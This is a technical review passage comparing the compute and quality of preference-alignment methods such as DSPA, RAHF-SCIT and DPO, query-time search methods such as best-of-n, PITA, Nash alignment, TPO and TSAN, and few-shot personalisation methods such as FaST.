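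That explanation is also incomplete. At the adapter learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, five updates can move each weight by only about 0.0015, which should barely change the model. Yet RAHF-SCIT's HellaSwag score fell by 5.4 points at N = 250, so the model changed considerably. A sweep that kept the number of updates fixed, or tuned it separately for each N, would make the cause easier to identify.

### Where the 4.47-fold and 3.2-fold ratios come from

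Wedgwood and colleagues estimate that RAHF-SCIT needs 4.47 times as much compute as DSPA for the alignment stage. They use the 2P and 6P rules and leave out SFT because all the methods share it.

*DSPA.* The model reads the prompt alone, the prompt with the chosen answer, and the prompt with the rejected answer. If each text is 1,000 tokens long, that is 5,000 tokens:

$$2P \times (1{,}000 + 2{,}000 + 2{,}000) = 10{,}000P$$

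For a model with 8 billion parameters, this comes to 8 × 10¹³ FLOPs per triple and 2 × 10¹⁶ for 250 triples.

*RAHF-SCIT, stage 1.* The model learns to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. Each triple supplies two answers, and two passes through the data make four training examples. The model reads each example under both the good and the bad instruction, with a length of 768 tokens:

$$4 \times 2 \times 768 \times 6P = 36{,}864P$$

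*RAHF-SCIT, stage 2.* To train the adapters, the software runs each example four times. Three forward passes collect activations, at 2P per token each, and one training pass takes 6P, for a total of 12P. With 0.02 updates per triple, 64 examples per update and 512 tokens per example, the stage takes

$$0.02 \times 64 \times 512 \times 12P \approx 7{,}864P$$

Together, the two stages take about 44,728P, or 4.47 times DSPA's 10,000P. DPO takes 32,000P, or 3.2 times as much as DSPA. The published estimate leaves out RepE, which needs only the two passes that include answers.

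| Method | FLOPs per triple | Relative to DSPA | Time for 250 triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepE | 8,000P | 0.8 | 2 minutes |
| DSPA | 10,000P | 1 | 3 minutes |
| DPO | 32,000P | 3.2 | 9 minutes |
| RAHF-SCIT | 44,728P | 4.47 | 12 minutes |

*Times are for an 8-billion-parameter model on one A100 at 40% utilization.*

DSPA could use slightly less compute than this. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that token, so the passes over the answers already compute everything the separate prompt pass does. Reusing those activations would reduce DSPA's total to 8,000P.

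The RAHF-SCIT estimate is much less certain, for two reasons. First, the calculation uses sequences of up to 2,000 tokens for DSPA, but 768 and then 512 tokens for RAHF-SCIT. If DSPA also processed 768 tokens per sequence (a 256-token prompt and a 512-token answer), it would need only 3,584P per triple, and the ratio would rise from 4.47 to 12.5. The published figure therefore understates DSPA's advantage on texts of equal length.

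Second, the calculation assumes two passes through the data in stage 1, but the table of settings lists 64. With 64 passes, stage 1 takes 32 times as much compute and the overall ratio rises to about 119. The 64 may be a batch size listed under the wrong name, since Liu and colleagues used two passes and the stage 2 calculation uses 64 examples per update.

If the figure of 64 is correct, RAHF-SCIT trained on each triple 64 times and DPO only once, which also affects the quality comparison. DPO could have made 37 passes with the same compute.

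### Time and memory

Wedgwood and colleagues also measured both methods on Gemma-2-9B with a single H200, an NVIDIA GPU with 141 GB of memory.

| | DSPA | RAHF-SCIT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 46 minutes | 8 hours 50 minutes | 11.5 |
| Peak memory | 33.1 GB | 140.8 GB | 4.3 |

*Source: Wedgwood and colleagues.*

They attribute the difference between the measured ratio of 11.5 and the calculated 4.47 to padding, gradient checkpointing and RAHF-SCIT's more complicated training loop. Text length could also account for much of the difference, since the calculation gives 12.5 if lengths are assumed equal. The measured ratio also fits two passes in stage 1 far better than 64.

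These runs almost certainly used far more than 250 triples, though the paper doesn't state the number. An H200 can perform about 990 trillion FLOPs per second. At 40% utilization, DSPA would process 250 triples of the assumed length in about a minute. In 46 minutes it could process about 12,000, or all 61,000 if the texts were about a fifth as long.

If the timings are for the full dataset, scaling them down to 250 triples gives about 11 seconds for DSPA and just over two minutes for RAHF-SCIT, not counting the time to load the model.

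The memory saving is more useful because it doesn't shrink when the dataset does. DSPA would fit on a 40 GB GPU, while the RAHF-SCIT run almost filled one of the largest GPUs available. But DPO also needs far less memory with LoRA, so DSPA's clear memory advantage is over methods that train all the weights.

In the abstract of the paper's first version, Wedgwood and colleagues wrote that DSPA could rival RAHF-SCIT with up to 4.47 times fewer alignment-stage FLOPs. They worded this more loosely in the later abstract, as rivalling "heavier alignment pipelines at a fraction of the compute", although the conclusion still gives the number. "Up to" is slightly odd in either version. Both methods' compute is proportional to the number of triples in this calculation, so the ratio is constant.

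### Unequal tuning

The quality comparison depends on how well each method's settings suited 250 triples. DPO's settings were the least suitable. Wedgwood and colleagues trained it with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and a β of 0.1 for a single pass, which is only two updates at a batch size of 128. Liu and colleagues trained their own DPO baseline for three passes, even though they had tens of thousands of triples.

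Wedgwood and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might improve DPO's scores, and they describe the full results as support for "a competitive lightweight alternative, not uniform dominance over DPO". They also point out that tuning itself takes compute, but at N = 250 the amount is small. Trying ten combinations of learning rate and training length, averaging five passes each, would take about seven hours on one A100 for an 8-billion-parameter model.

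Too few updates can't explain all of DPO's poor results. An undertrained model should score about the same as the starting model, but DPO on 250 triples reduced Gemma-2-9B's AlpacaEval win rate by 4.6 percentage points. Using all 61,000 triples, with 244 times as much training, reduced it by 3.7 points. For Gemma-2-2B, the drops were 2.1 and 1.7 points. If DPO itself were causing the harm, the drop would normally change more between a very short run and a very long one. The runs may share some other problem, such as text formatted differently in training and testing. Until someone finds the cause, these scores are weak evidence about DPO on small datasets.

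RepE may have been at a disadvantage too. Wedgwood and colleagues applied it at the layer they had chosen for DSPA's edits, which is layer 24 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B and 39 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. Dense changes often work better in the middle of a model. Liu and colleagues compared three ranges of layers in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B:

| Layers changed | RAHF-SCIT: AlpacaEval | RAHF-Dual: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
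| 2 to 12 | 62.4% | 58.3% |
| 10 to 20 | 87.4% | 87.0% |
| 20 to 30 | 76.3% | 26.9% |

*Source: Liu and colleagues.*

These methods train adapters instead of adding a direction, so the best layers for RepE could differ. But on Qwen3-8B, where DSPA's output layer is halfway through the model, RepE had its largest MT-Bench gain at N = 250. Searching over layers and strengths might narrow RepE's gap with DSPA. RepE also needs less compute to prepare.

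DSPA had much more tuning, using the same MT-Bench questions as the final comparison. If ten settings were equally good and each score had a random error of 0.1, the highest score would be about 0.15 too high, which is close to DSPA's lead over RAHF-SCIT.

The actual bias is probably smaller, because a different judge produced the final scores and only luck specific to these 80 questions would carry over. The Qwen3-8B result is also less exposed to this bias, because the tuning experiments used only the Gemma models. DSPA's small lead over the other three methods on Qwen3-8B is therefore its most convincing MT-Bench result at N = 250.

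### Data and compute from outside the 250 triples

All four methods benefited from the HH-RLHF data used to fine-tune the starting models. DSPA benefited a second time on the Gemma models, because Wedgwood and colleagues also fine-tuned its SAEs on HH-RLHF. The first batch of that dataset alone contains 86,000 comparisons, 344 times as many as the 250 triples in the restricted test. SAE training uses no preference labels, but it adapts the features to the kind of conversation the preferences are about.

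This probably makes the map easier to learn from a small sample, because there are fewer serious candidates to tell apart. Wedgwood and colleagues used the 16 lowest entries in each row of the map to list the output features that DSPA would be most likely to suppress in Gemma-2-9B. The original SAEs gave 186 different features, and the fine-tuned ones gave only 83.

When DSPA only suppressed features, fine-tuning the SAEs on conversations clearly improved the results on Gemma-2-9B but made little difference on Gemma-2-2B. For Qwen3-8B, Wedgwood and colleagues used published SAEs, and DSPA kept 77% of its full-data gain. Fine-tuning the SAEs therefore doesn't seem essential for learning from 250 triples.

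The 4.47-fold and 3.2-fold ratios leave out the compute for the SAEs. For Gemma-2-9B, a rough estimate is 19.4 billion FLOPs per token to train both SAEs, if one pass through the language model supplies activations for both. That pass takes 18 billion FLOPs per token. Each SAE has about 117 million weights, so training it takes about 0.7 billion more.

Suppose fine-tuning makes two passes over 86,000 comparisons, each with a chosen and a rejected text that average 200 tokens. It would then process 69 million tokens, which takes 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The full HH-RLHF dataset is larger, so this is likely an underestimate.

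Training the original SAEs took much more compute. They belong to Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google trained for the Gemma 2 models. AlphaNeural's *Gemma Scope* page lists 4 billion training tokens for SAEs of this width, which comes to 7.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for a pair.

| Computation for Gemma-2-9B | FLOPs | Relative to DSPA's map |
|---|---|---|
| DSPA's map from 250 triples | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ | 1 |
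| DPO on 250 triples | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3.2 |
| Fine-tuning two SAEs on HH-RLHF | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 60 |
| DPO on 61,000 triples | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 780 |
| Training two SAEs from scratch | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3,400 |

*Estimates use the 2P and 6P rules, with prompts and answers of 1,000 tokens for DSPA and DPO.*

Fine-tuning the SAEs takes about 60 times as much compute as building the map, and 19 times as much as DPO on the same 250 triples. DSPA therefore takes more compute to prepare than DPO for a developer who wants to align one model once and has to fine-tune the SAEs. If no SAEs exist for the model, training them takes over four times as much compute as DPO on all of UltraFeedback.

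When many people use the same SAEs, the compute saved on each map can offset the compute used to fine-tune them. Each new map built from 250 triples takes about 5 × 10¹⁶ fewer FLOPs than DPO, so about 27 maps would offset the fine-tuning, ignoring the extra compute for each answer. A developer who can download suitable SAEs doesn't need to train them. Wedgwood and colleagues list the need for SAEs as a limitation and expect DSPA to apply more widely as developers publish good SAEs for more models.

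The outside data are harder to ignore than the outside compute. HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback both concern helpful conversation with an assistant, so the starting models and the Gemma SAEs had already adapted to much the same kind of conversation as in the 250 triples. A developer with 250 judgments about legal drafting, or about a language with little digital text, would have no comparable advantage. Using triples from a specialised domain that the earlier training data didn't cover would make the experiment more informative about such cases.

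## Searching for a better answer at query time

Search methods generate or examine many possible answers to each query and use a reward model to pick the best. They don't change the language model or its activations, so they need no training run for it, but each answer can take 10 to 100 times as much compute as usual. Steering, which makes a small change to each answer, adds only about 1%.

### Best-of-n sampling

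Best-of-n sampling generates several answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. It doesn't require access to the language model's weights, so it also works on models that companies offer only as an online service.

Suppose that the prompt and each answer are 1,000 tokens long and that the reward model is as large as the language model. The language model reads the prompt once, at 2,000P FLOPs, and writes n answers at 2,000P each. The reward model reads the same tokens, which doubles the total:

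$$2 \times (2{,}000P + 2{,}000P \times n) = 4{,}000P \times (n+1)$$

An ordinary answer takes 4,000P, so best-of-n takes n + 1 times as much compute. A smaller reward model reduces that multiple. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model and a 70-billion-parameter language model, best-of-16 takes 9.5 times as much compute as an ordinary answer, instead of 17 times.

Quality improves much more slowly than compute grows. The table shows the expected gain if answer quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

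| n | Compute relative to one answer | Gain with a perfect reward model | Gain with a reward model that ranks 56% of pairs correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.56σ | 0.11σ |
| 4 | 5 | 1.03σ | 0.21σ |
| 16 | 17 | 1.77σ | 0.35σ |
| 64 | 65 | 2.34σ | 0.47σ |

With the weak reward model, even 64 answers achieve less than a perfect reward model achieves with two.

### Searching hard with a weak reward model

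The last column is optimistic because it assumes that the reward model's errors are also normally distributed, in which case more search always helps a little. Real reward models badly overrate some unusual answers, and searching with a larger n turns up more of them.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton modeled the true gain as d(a − bd), where d is √(log n − (n − 1)/n) for best-of-n sampling. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1.0 with about 147 answers. If the reward model is worse and b is 0.5, the gain peaks at 0.5 with only six answers and falls back to zero by 147, so sampling that many does no better than sampling one.

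*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) tested three language models on the GSM8K maths problems. As the number of sampled answers, n, grew, the reward model's score kept rising, while the share of correct answers rose and then fell. A developer therefore can't tell from the reward model's scores when to stop increasing n, and needs other evidence, such as known correct answers or people's comparisons of the answers at a few values of n.

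Researchers have also proposed more cautious ways to select an answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses pessimism, lowering an answer's estimated value when the estimate is uncertain, without retraining the reward model. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several reward models and calibrates their weights. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that a modified version of best-of-n eliminates this kind of exploitation when success is measured by win rate. These methods can limit the damage from a reward model's errors, but they can't supply preference information that the model never learned.

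### Reward models as borrowed preference data

A developer can use search without collecting preference triples only if someone else has already used them to train the reward model. Downloading a published reward model still means relying on the comparisons used to train it, which may number in the tens of thousands or more. This can work very well for general helpfulness, because most published reward models were trained on judgments of it.

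It works less well when the developer's 250 triples record something unusual, such as how one law firm likes its contracts drafted. A published reward model may not capture that preference at all, and one trained on the triples alone would probably rank answers barely better than chance. The triples may be more useful for choosing among published reward models. They are enough to measure a reward model's accuracy with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the developer could distinguish a model that matches the firm's preferences 70% of the time from one that matches them 55% of the time.

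### Guiding the model token by token

Best-of-n sampling wastes effort on answers that go wrong early. Reward-guided decoding intervenes at each token instead. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general rule:

$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1}) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})\; e^{\,w\, r(x,\, y_{1:t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the next token, $r$ scores the text up to and including that token, and $w$ sets the strength of the guidance. If two tokens are equally likely without guidance and one scores a point higher, a $w$ of 1 makes that token about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

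An early version, ARGS (alignment as reward-guided search), considers only the most likely next tokens. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes a setup in which a reward model scores the text so far with each of 25 candidate tokens added, and ARGS picks the token with the best combination of likelihood and reward. The reward model processes 25 tokens for every one that ARGS keeps. If the software reuses its work on the earlier text, a 1,000-token answer takes about 56,000P, the same as best-of-13.

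Ordinary reward models learn from finished answers, so their scores for partial answers may not be informative. Guiding a search well requires predicting how the whole answer will turn out, which is the harder function that Shi and colleagues say DPO must learn. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) describes a compromise that works in blocks of tokens. The method keeps several partial answers, uses a reward model to drop the weak ones, and varies how many it keeps from block to block without changing the total compute.

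A guide takes much less compute if it scores every possible next token in a single pass, as a language model does. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains such a guide for models that process images and text. It multiplies the main model's probability for each token by the guide's probability, raised to a power that sets the guide's influence. A guide with 7 billion parameters would add about 10% to the compute of a model with 70 billion. However, the guide needs its own training on preference data.

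### PITA: learning the guide directly from preferences

The usual way to train a guide is to fit a reward model to preferences and then teach the guide to predict the rewards. Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *PITA*, skip the reward model. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The guided model writes an answer up to a random point.
2. From there, the frozen model finishes the answer in two ways. One version always takes the likeliest token, and the other samples tokens at random.
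3. A judge picks the better version.
4. The guide learns to predict the probability $p$ that a sampled version beats the likeliest-token version.

When the model answers a query, PITA multiplies each token's probability by $(p/(1-p))^{1/\eta}$, where a smaller $\eta$ makes the adjustment stronger. With $\eta = 1$, the probability of a token with $p = 0.75$ triples relative to that of a token with $p = 0.5$.

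Bobbili and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter guide with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K. They compared PITA with Q#, which trains its guide on whether each answer is correct, and with Q#-HF, which first learns a reward model from preferences.

| Method | One answer correct | Majority of eight answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B alone | 69.1% | 85.8% |
| Q# (true correctness) | 78.4% | 88.1% |
| PITA | 77.1% | 86.2% |
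| Q#-HF (learned reward model) | 67.2% | 78.1% |
| PITA, one round of training | 74.8% | 86.1% |
| Q#-HF, half the reward-model data | 49.9% | 72.0% |

*Source: Bobbili and colleagues.*

PITA nearly matched Q#, while guidance from the learned reward model was worse than no guidance. Halving the reward model's data cut accuracy by another 17 points. A poor reward model can make answers much worse when it influences every token.

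PITA's result is less informative about small sets of human preferences. The judge always preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one, so the labels contained much of the same information as Q#'s. PITA trained on about 6,750 questions, each of which could supply several comparisons. On a task that depends more on taste, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, PITA raised the average sentiment classifier score from −0.52 to 0.01. Q#-HF reached −0.44, and Q#, which learned from the classifier's own scores, reached 0.22.

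### Nash alignment: preferences that one score can't represent

Most of these methods give each answer a single score. Suppose a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of users then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A also scores higher than C.

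*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) uses a preference model that compares answers in pairs. Its first method, Best-of-Nash, draws n answers, compares every pair, and finds probabilities for choosing among them such that no single answer would win more than half the time against one picked this way. This is a Nash equilibrium, a concept from game theory. In the example, the method picks A, B or C with equal probability. If one answer beats all the others, it always picks that one. The second method, Nash Mirror Descent, approaches the same solution in small steps and is faster once the comparisons are done.

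Hosseini and colleagues tested both methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with 64 answers per prompt. A judge model compared the selected answers with reference answers for 100 prompts from each dataset. The researchers also tried a simpler rule, Borda, which picks the answer with the highest average win rate against the other 63.

| Dataset | Starting model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Borda |
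|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% | 45.7% |

*Win rates count a draw as half a win. Source: Hosseini and colleagues.*

The gains over the starting model are large, but little of that seems to come from handling cycles, since Borda did almost as well. In 73.8% of the sets of 64 answers that Hosseini and colleagues checked, Borda's choice beat every other answer, so it was also the equilibrium's choice.

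A separate test on HelpSteer2, with 128 answers per prompt, used a reward model and a pairwise preference model trained on the same data. Best-of-Nash won 68.0% of comparisons and ordinary best-of-n won 64.0%. If this test also used 100 prompts, a four-point lead could easily be due to chance. Best-of-Nash also roughly matched a DPO model on TLDR, but that model's DPO training had used only the other two datasets.

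Hosseini and colleagues prove that the worst-case shortfall of both methods is proportional to εC, where ε is the preference model's typical error and C is large when the language model rarely writes some of the possible answers. They also prove that no query-time method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The guarantee is of little use for open-ended text, because C is at least as large as the number of possible answers and the guarantee requires even more samples than that. But the theorem does show that sampling more answers can't remove the preference model's errors.

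The number of comparisons also grows with the square of n, so 64 answers make 2,016 pairs. If the preference model is as large as the language model and reads the prompt and both answers each time, one query takes about 12 million P, while DPO on 250 triples takes 8 million P in total. A smaller preference model greatly reduces the compute, and one with 0.4 billion parameters performed about as well on TLDR as one with 8 billion.

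### TPO: sample, score, critique, rewrite

Best-of-n sampling can only choose from what the model happens to write. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, use the reward model's scores to help the model write something better. Their method, TPO, works as follows:

1. *Sample.* The model writes five answers to the query.
2. *Score.* A reward model scores them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.
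3. *Critique.* The model reads both and explains the strengths of the chosen answer and the weaknesses of the rejected one. It then turns this critique into instructions for improvement.
4. *Rewrite.* The model follows the instructions to write five new answers. The reward model scores these, and TPO selects a new best and worst from all the answers so far.

TPO usually repeats steps 3 and 4 once, for a total of 15 answers, and returns the one with the highest score. In one example, the query was how to get water in the desert. According to the critique, the chosen answer did well to explain several methods, and the rejected one was oversimplified. The instructions that followed were to add more examples and give the limits of each method.

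Li and colleagues use terms from training, calling the critique a "textual loss" and the instructions a "textual gradient". But the weights never change, so improvements made for one query don't carry over to the next.

They tested TPO on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model whose only post-training was SFT. For comparison, they trained the same model with DPO on prompts from UltraFeedback and included Meta's Instruct version, which had much more extensive training.

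| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 27.8% | 16.8% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| SFT, then DPO | 32.3% | 23.1% | 50.4% | 63.4% |
| Instruct | 36.9% | 34.9% | 59.0% | 66.4% |
| SFT with TPO (two rewrites, 5 answers each time) | 33.0% | 40.5% | 69.7% | 71.2% |
| SFT with TPO (five rewrites, 20 answers each time) | 37.8% | 55.7% | 77.5% | 71.8% |

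*Arena-Hard gives win rates against an early GPT-4 on difficult prompts. MATH-500 gives the share of maths problems solved. Source: Li and colleagues.*

TPO beat DPO on all four measures, but much of its lead on AlpacaEval comes from longer answers. Standard TPO led DPO by 17.4 points in raw win rate, but by only 0.7 after correcting for length. The Arena-Hard scores here aren't corrected for length, so they may be inflated too. The maths result is stronger evidence, because making an answer longer doesn't make it correct.

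The comparison also doesn't show whether TPO saves preference data. Li and colleagues made the DPO triples by having the SFT model write five answers to each prompt and a reward model pick the best and worst. TPO used the same reward model at query time. Both methods therefore got their preferences from the same source and differed only in when they used the compute.

GPT-4 also preferred TPO's answers to those from best-of-30 sampling in 65.2% of comparisons, and to those from best-of-60 in 57.5%. With 2,048-token answers, best-of-30 takes about 9.6 petaFLOPs (PFLOPs, 10¹⁵ FLOPs) using the 70-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Li and colleagues put TPO at 9.3 PFLOPs, so rewriting seems to be a better use of about the same compute, unless length influenced GPT-4's preferences.

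TPO failed on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The average reward score of the model's answers fell with each rewrite, whereas the larger models' scores rose. Li and colleagues conclude that a model must be good enough at following instructions to understand a critique and act on it. Because TPO returns the best answer from any round, the final result should still score at least as well as best-of-5, but the rewrites waste compute. This is a serious limitation for developers with little hardware, who are the most likely to use a model this small.

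### TSAN: combining several good answers

*Textual Self-Attention Network* (TSAN; Mo, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) changed TPO's rewriting step. TPO compares the best answer with the worst, but different answers may be good in different ways. In TSAN, the model reads up to four of the highest-scoring answers, analyses what each does well, and writes a new answer that combines their strengths. It then critiques that answer and writes four revisions, and the cycle repeats three to five times.

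The "self-attention" in the name is an analogy: the model weighs up whole answers in words, instead of calculating numerical weights for tokens.

Results were mixed on a compressed version of the same 70-billion-parameter SFT model. After three cycles, TSAN scored higher than TPO on Arena-Hard 2 (8.4% against 6.0%) and slightly higher on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 (18.6% against 18.0%). TPO scored higher on MATH-500 (32.0% against 28.2%) and raw AlpacaEval 2 (20.2% against 17.1%). The starting model solved only 22% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 62% in Li and colleagues' tests, so something about the compression or the test setup probably lowered its score.

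TSAN did better on gpt-oss 20B, an open model from OpenAI, where it raised the length-controlled win rate from 61.6% to 67.9%, compared with 63.9% for TPO. On Qwen-3-Plus, however, the raw win rate rose from 68.4% to 69.9% while the length-controlled rate fell from 65.1% to 57.6%, which suggests the answers mostly became longer.

TSAN raised reward scores on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where TPO lowered them, and this is the most useful finding for small models. Mo and colleagues suggest that comparing concrete answers is easier for a weak model than interpreting an abstract critique. But their only scores for this model come from the reward model that guided the search, so it isn't clear that the answers improved.

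### When training becomes cheaper than search

The number of queries at which search has used as much extra compute as training is

$$\text{break-even} = \frac{\text{training FLOPs}}{\text{extra FLOPs per query}}$$

Li and colleagues estimate that their DPO run on 64,000 triples took 72,840 PFLOPs. TPO uses 9.3 PFLOPs per query, so it reaches that total after about 7,800 queries. TSAN uses 11.78 PFLOPs per query and reaches it after about 6,200. A service with 1,000 queries a day would reach that total in about a week with either method.

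Li and colleagues present TPO's compute as negligible by comparing one query with the whole training run. They put the ratio at "less than 0.01%", although their figures give 0.013%. TPO uses this compute again for every query, so the ratio is relevant only to someone who plans to run very few queries.

Their training figure may be too low. By the 2P and 6P rules, DPO on 64,000 triples takes about 147,000 PFLOPs if both texts in each triple are 2,048 tokens long, the maximum they allowed. That would double the break-even to about 15,800 queries. Generating the five answers per prompt for the training data could add 92,000 PFLOPs and raise the break-even to about 26,000 queries.

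Training on only 250 triples takes so little compute that search uses more after few queries. Scaling the published DPO figure down to 250 triples gives 285 PFLOPs, which TPO would use in 31 queries. The next table instead estimates compute with the 2P and 6P rules, assuming texts of 1,000 tokens and a reward or preference model as large as the language model.

| Method | Compute relative to one answer | Break-even with DPO on 250 triples | Break-even with DPO on 61,000 triples |
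|---|---|---|---|
| Guide a tenth of the model's size | 1.1 | 20,000 queries | 4.9 million queries |
| Token-by-token guidance, 25 candidates | 14 | 154 queries | 37,500 queries |
| Best-of-16 | 17 | 125 queries | 30,500 queries |
| TPO, two rewrites | 27 | 77 queries | 18,800 queries |
| Best-of-Nash, 64 answers | 3,060 | Less than one query | 160 queries |

*The figures leave out the training of the reward models, preference models and guides.*

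These numbers measure only compute. DPO on 250 triples may not improve the model at all, in which case its low compute use is no advantage. Search with a good published reward model could still help if the reward model's scores match the developer's preferences.

A developer with many queries to answer can also use such a reward model to make training data, as Li and colleagues did for their DPO model. Writing five answers to a prompt, scoring them and training on the best and worst takes about 56,000P. Doing this for 10,000 prompts takes as much extra compute as answering 8,750 queries with best-of-16, and later answers take no more compute than usual.

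Training also avoids a delay for users. TPO writes its first answers, then twice writes a critique, instructions and new answers. Even if the hardware generates each set of five answers in parallel, a user waits for seven texts written one after another instead of one. With TPO, however, a developer can change what the system favours by replacing the reward model, without retraining the language model.

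## Learning one person's preferences from a few choices

Searching with a published reward model works when a user wants roughly what most people want. Individual tastes are harder to predict. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models judge answers for particular users. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in every domain. Larger reward models weren't reliably better. InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 66% to 75%, and the 20-billion-parameter version scored 63% to 67%.

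Only the user can supply the missing information about their preferences, so developers need methods that learn from a few dozen choices or fewer and use little enough compute to repeat for every user.

### What one model per user costs

Suppose each user makes 50 choices between two answers, and a developer uses those choices to train a separate 8-billion-parameter model for each user with DPO, in ten passes. At 32,000P FLOPs per triple per pass, training each model takes 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, or 17 minutes on an A100 at 40% utilization. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs 57 cents per user, or $570,000 for a million users. The developer has to pay this again whenever it switches to a better base model.

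| Method | GPU time per user | GPU-hours for a million users | Storage per user | Storage for a million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all weights | 17 minutes | 285,000 | 16 GB | 16,000 TB |
| DPO with LoRA (rank 16) | 13 minutes | 214,000 | 84 MB | 84 TB |
| DSPA map (one pass) | 32 seconds | 8,900 | 3 MB | 3 TB |

*Estimates for an 8-billion-parameter model and texts of 1,000 tokens.*

LoRA saves little compute here, but it reduces storage by a factor of about 190. It also makes the models more efficient to run because all users share the original weights, so a GPU can use those weights for many users' answers at once. It couldn't do this if every user had a completely separate model.

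### FaST: 20 numbers per user

*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem Personalized Preference Alignment with Limited Data. In its version, every user answers the same questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions by picking one of several answers to each. The developer then trains one model per user, possibly on the user's own device to keep the choices private.

The study introduces two datasets for learning one person's preferences from a few choices. DnD has 10 characters from a fantasy role-playing game and 129 situations, each with three possible actions. ELIP has 100 open-ended questions with four answers each, and eight users who differ in whether they want child-friendly or expert, concise or detailed, and humorous or impersonal answers. GPT-4o played each character and user and made the choices, so none come from real people.

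FaST works as follows:

1. *Find features.* GPT-4o reads the whole questionnaire, without any user's choices, and lists 20 ways in which the answers differ. For ELIP, these include humour, technical jargon and precision.
2. *Score the answers.* A small language model rates every answer on every feature from 1 to 5. If it is torn between two ratings, FaST averages them by their probabilities.
3. *Fit the user's weights.* FaST finds the 20 weights that best explain the user's choices.
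4. *Train the model.* The language model writes new answers, FaST scores them with the user's weights, and the model trains on the results.

The reward for answer $r$ to question $q$ is a weighted sum of its feature ratings $\phi_f$, and the probability that user $u$ picks it from $K$ options extends the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$R_u(q,r) = \sum_{f=1}^{20} \lambda_f\, \phi_f(q,r), \qquad P(r \mid q) = \frac{e^{R_u(q,r)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{R_u(q,r_k)}}$$

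For the ELIP user who likes child-friendly, concise and humorous answers, FaST learned weights of 0.41 for humour and −0.27 for precision. If one answer rates 5 for humour and 2 for precision, and an otherwise equal answer rates 1 for humour and 5 for precision, the first answer's reward is 2.45 higher. FaST therefore predicts that this user would choose the first answer 92% of the time.

FaST has so few weights that overfitting is limited. It predicted the user's choice on 69.4% of new questions on DnD after learning from 64 questions, and on 75.3% on ELIP after learning from 50. An ordinary reward model reached 63.9% and 72.0%, although it was right on at least 96% of its training questions. FaST's lead shrank to 1.3 points on DnD and 0.1 on ELIP when the small model that rates the features was Llama 3.2 3B instead of Phi-4-Mini.

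Fitting the weights for all eight ELIP users took 7 seconds on a CPU, compared with 50 minutes on an A100 for the ordinary reward models. The 7 seconds exclude the time to compute the feature ratings, but the developer computes these only once because they are the same for every user.

Step 4 takes far more compute. In one version, rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), the model writes ten answers to each question, trains on the best one, and repeats this five times. For 50 questions, this produces 2,500 answers per user, and rating each on 20 features takes 50,000 forward passes. If every text is about 200 tokens long, the ratings account for about 90% of the compute, and the total is more than five times that of DPO on the same choices. FaST therefore reduces the labels and storage needed for the reward model, but not the compute needed to adapt the language model.

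*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a way to score answers with less compute. Its ranker has about a million parameters and uses activations that the language model has already computed while generating text, so it adds almost no compute. It learns from a user's past interactions instead of labelled comparisons.

Thonet and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rate, from 0 to 5, how well a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers suited each user. The table shows the gain over the same model without personalisation.

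| Method | DnD | ELIP |
|---|---|---|
| Five similar questions and the user's choices in the prompt | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| All training choices in the prompt; the model describes the user before answering | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| DPO | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward model with RFT | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| FaST with best-of-10 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| FaST with DPO on newly written answers | 0.48 | 0.42 |
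| FaST with RFT | 0.46 | 0.57 |

*Source: Thonet and colleagues.*

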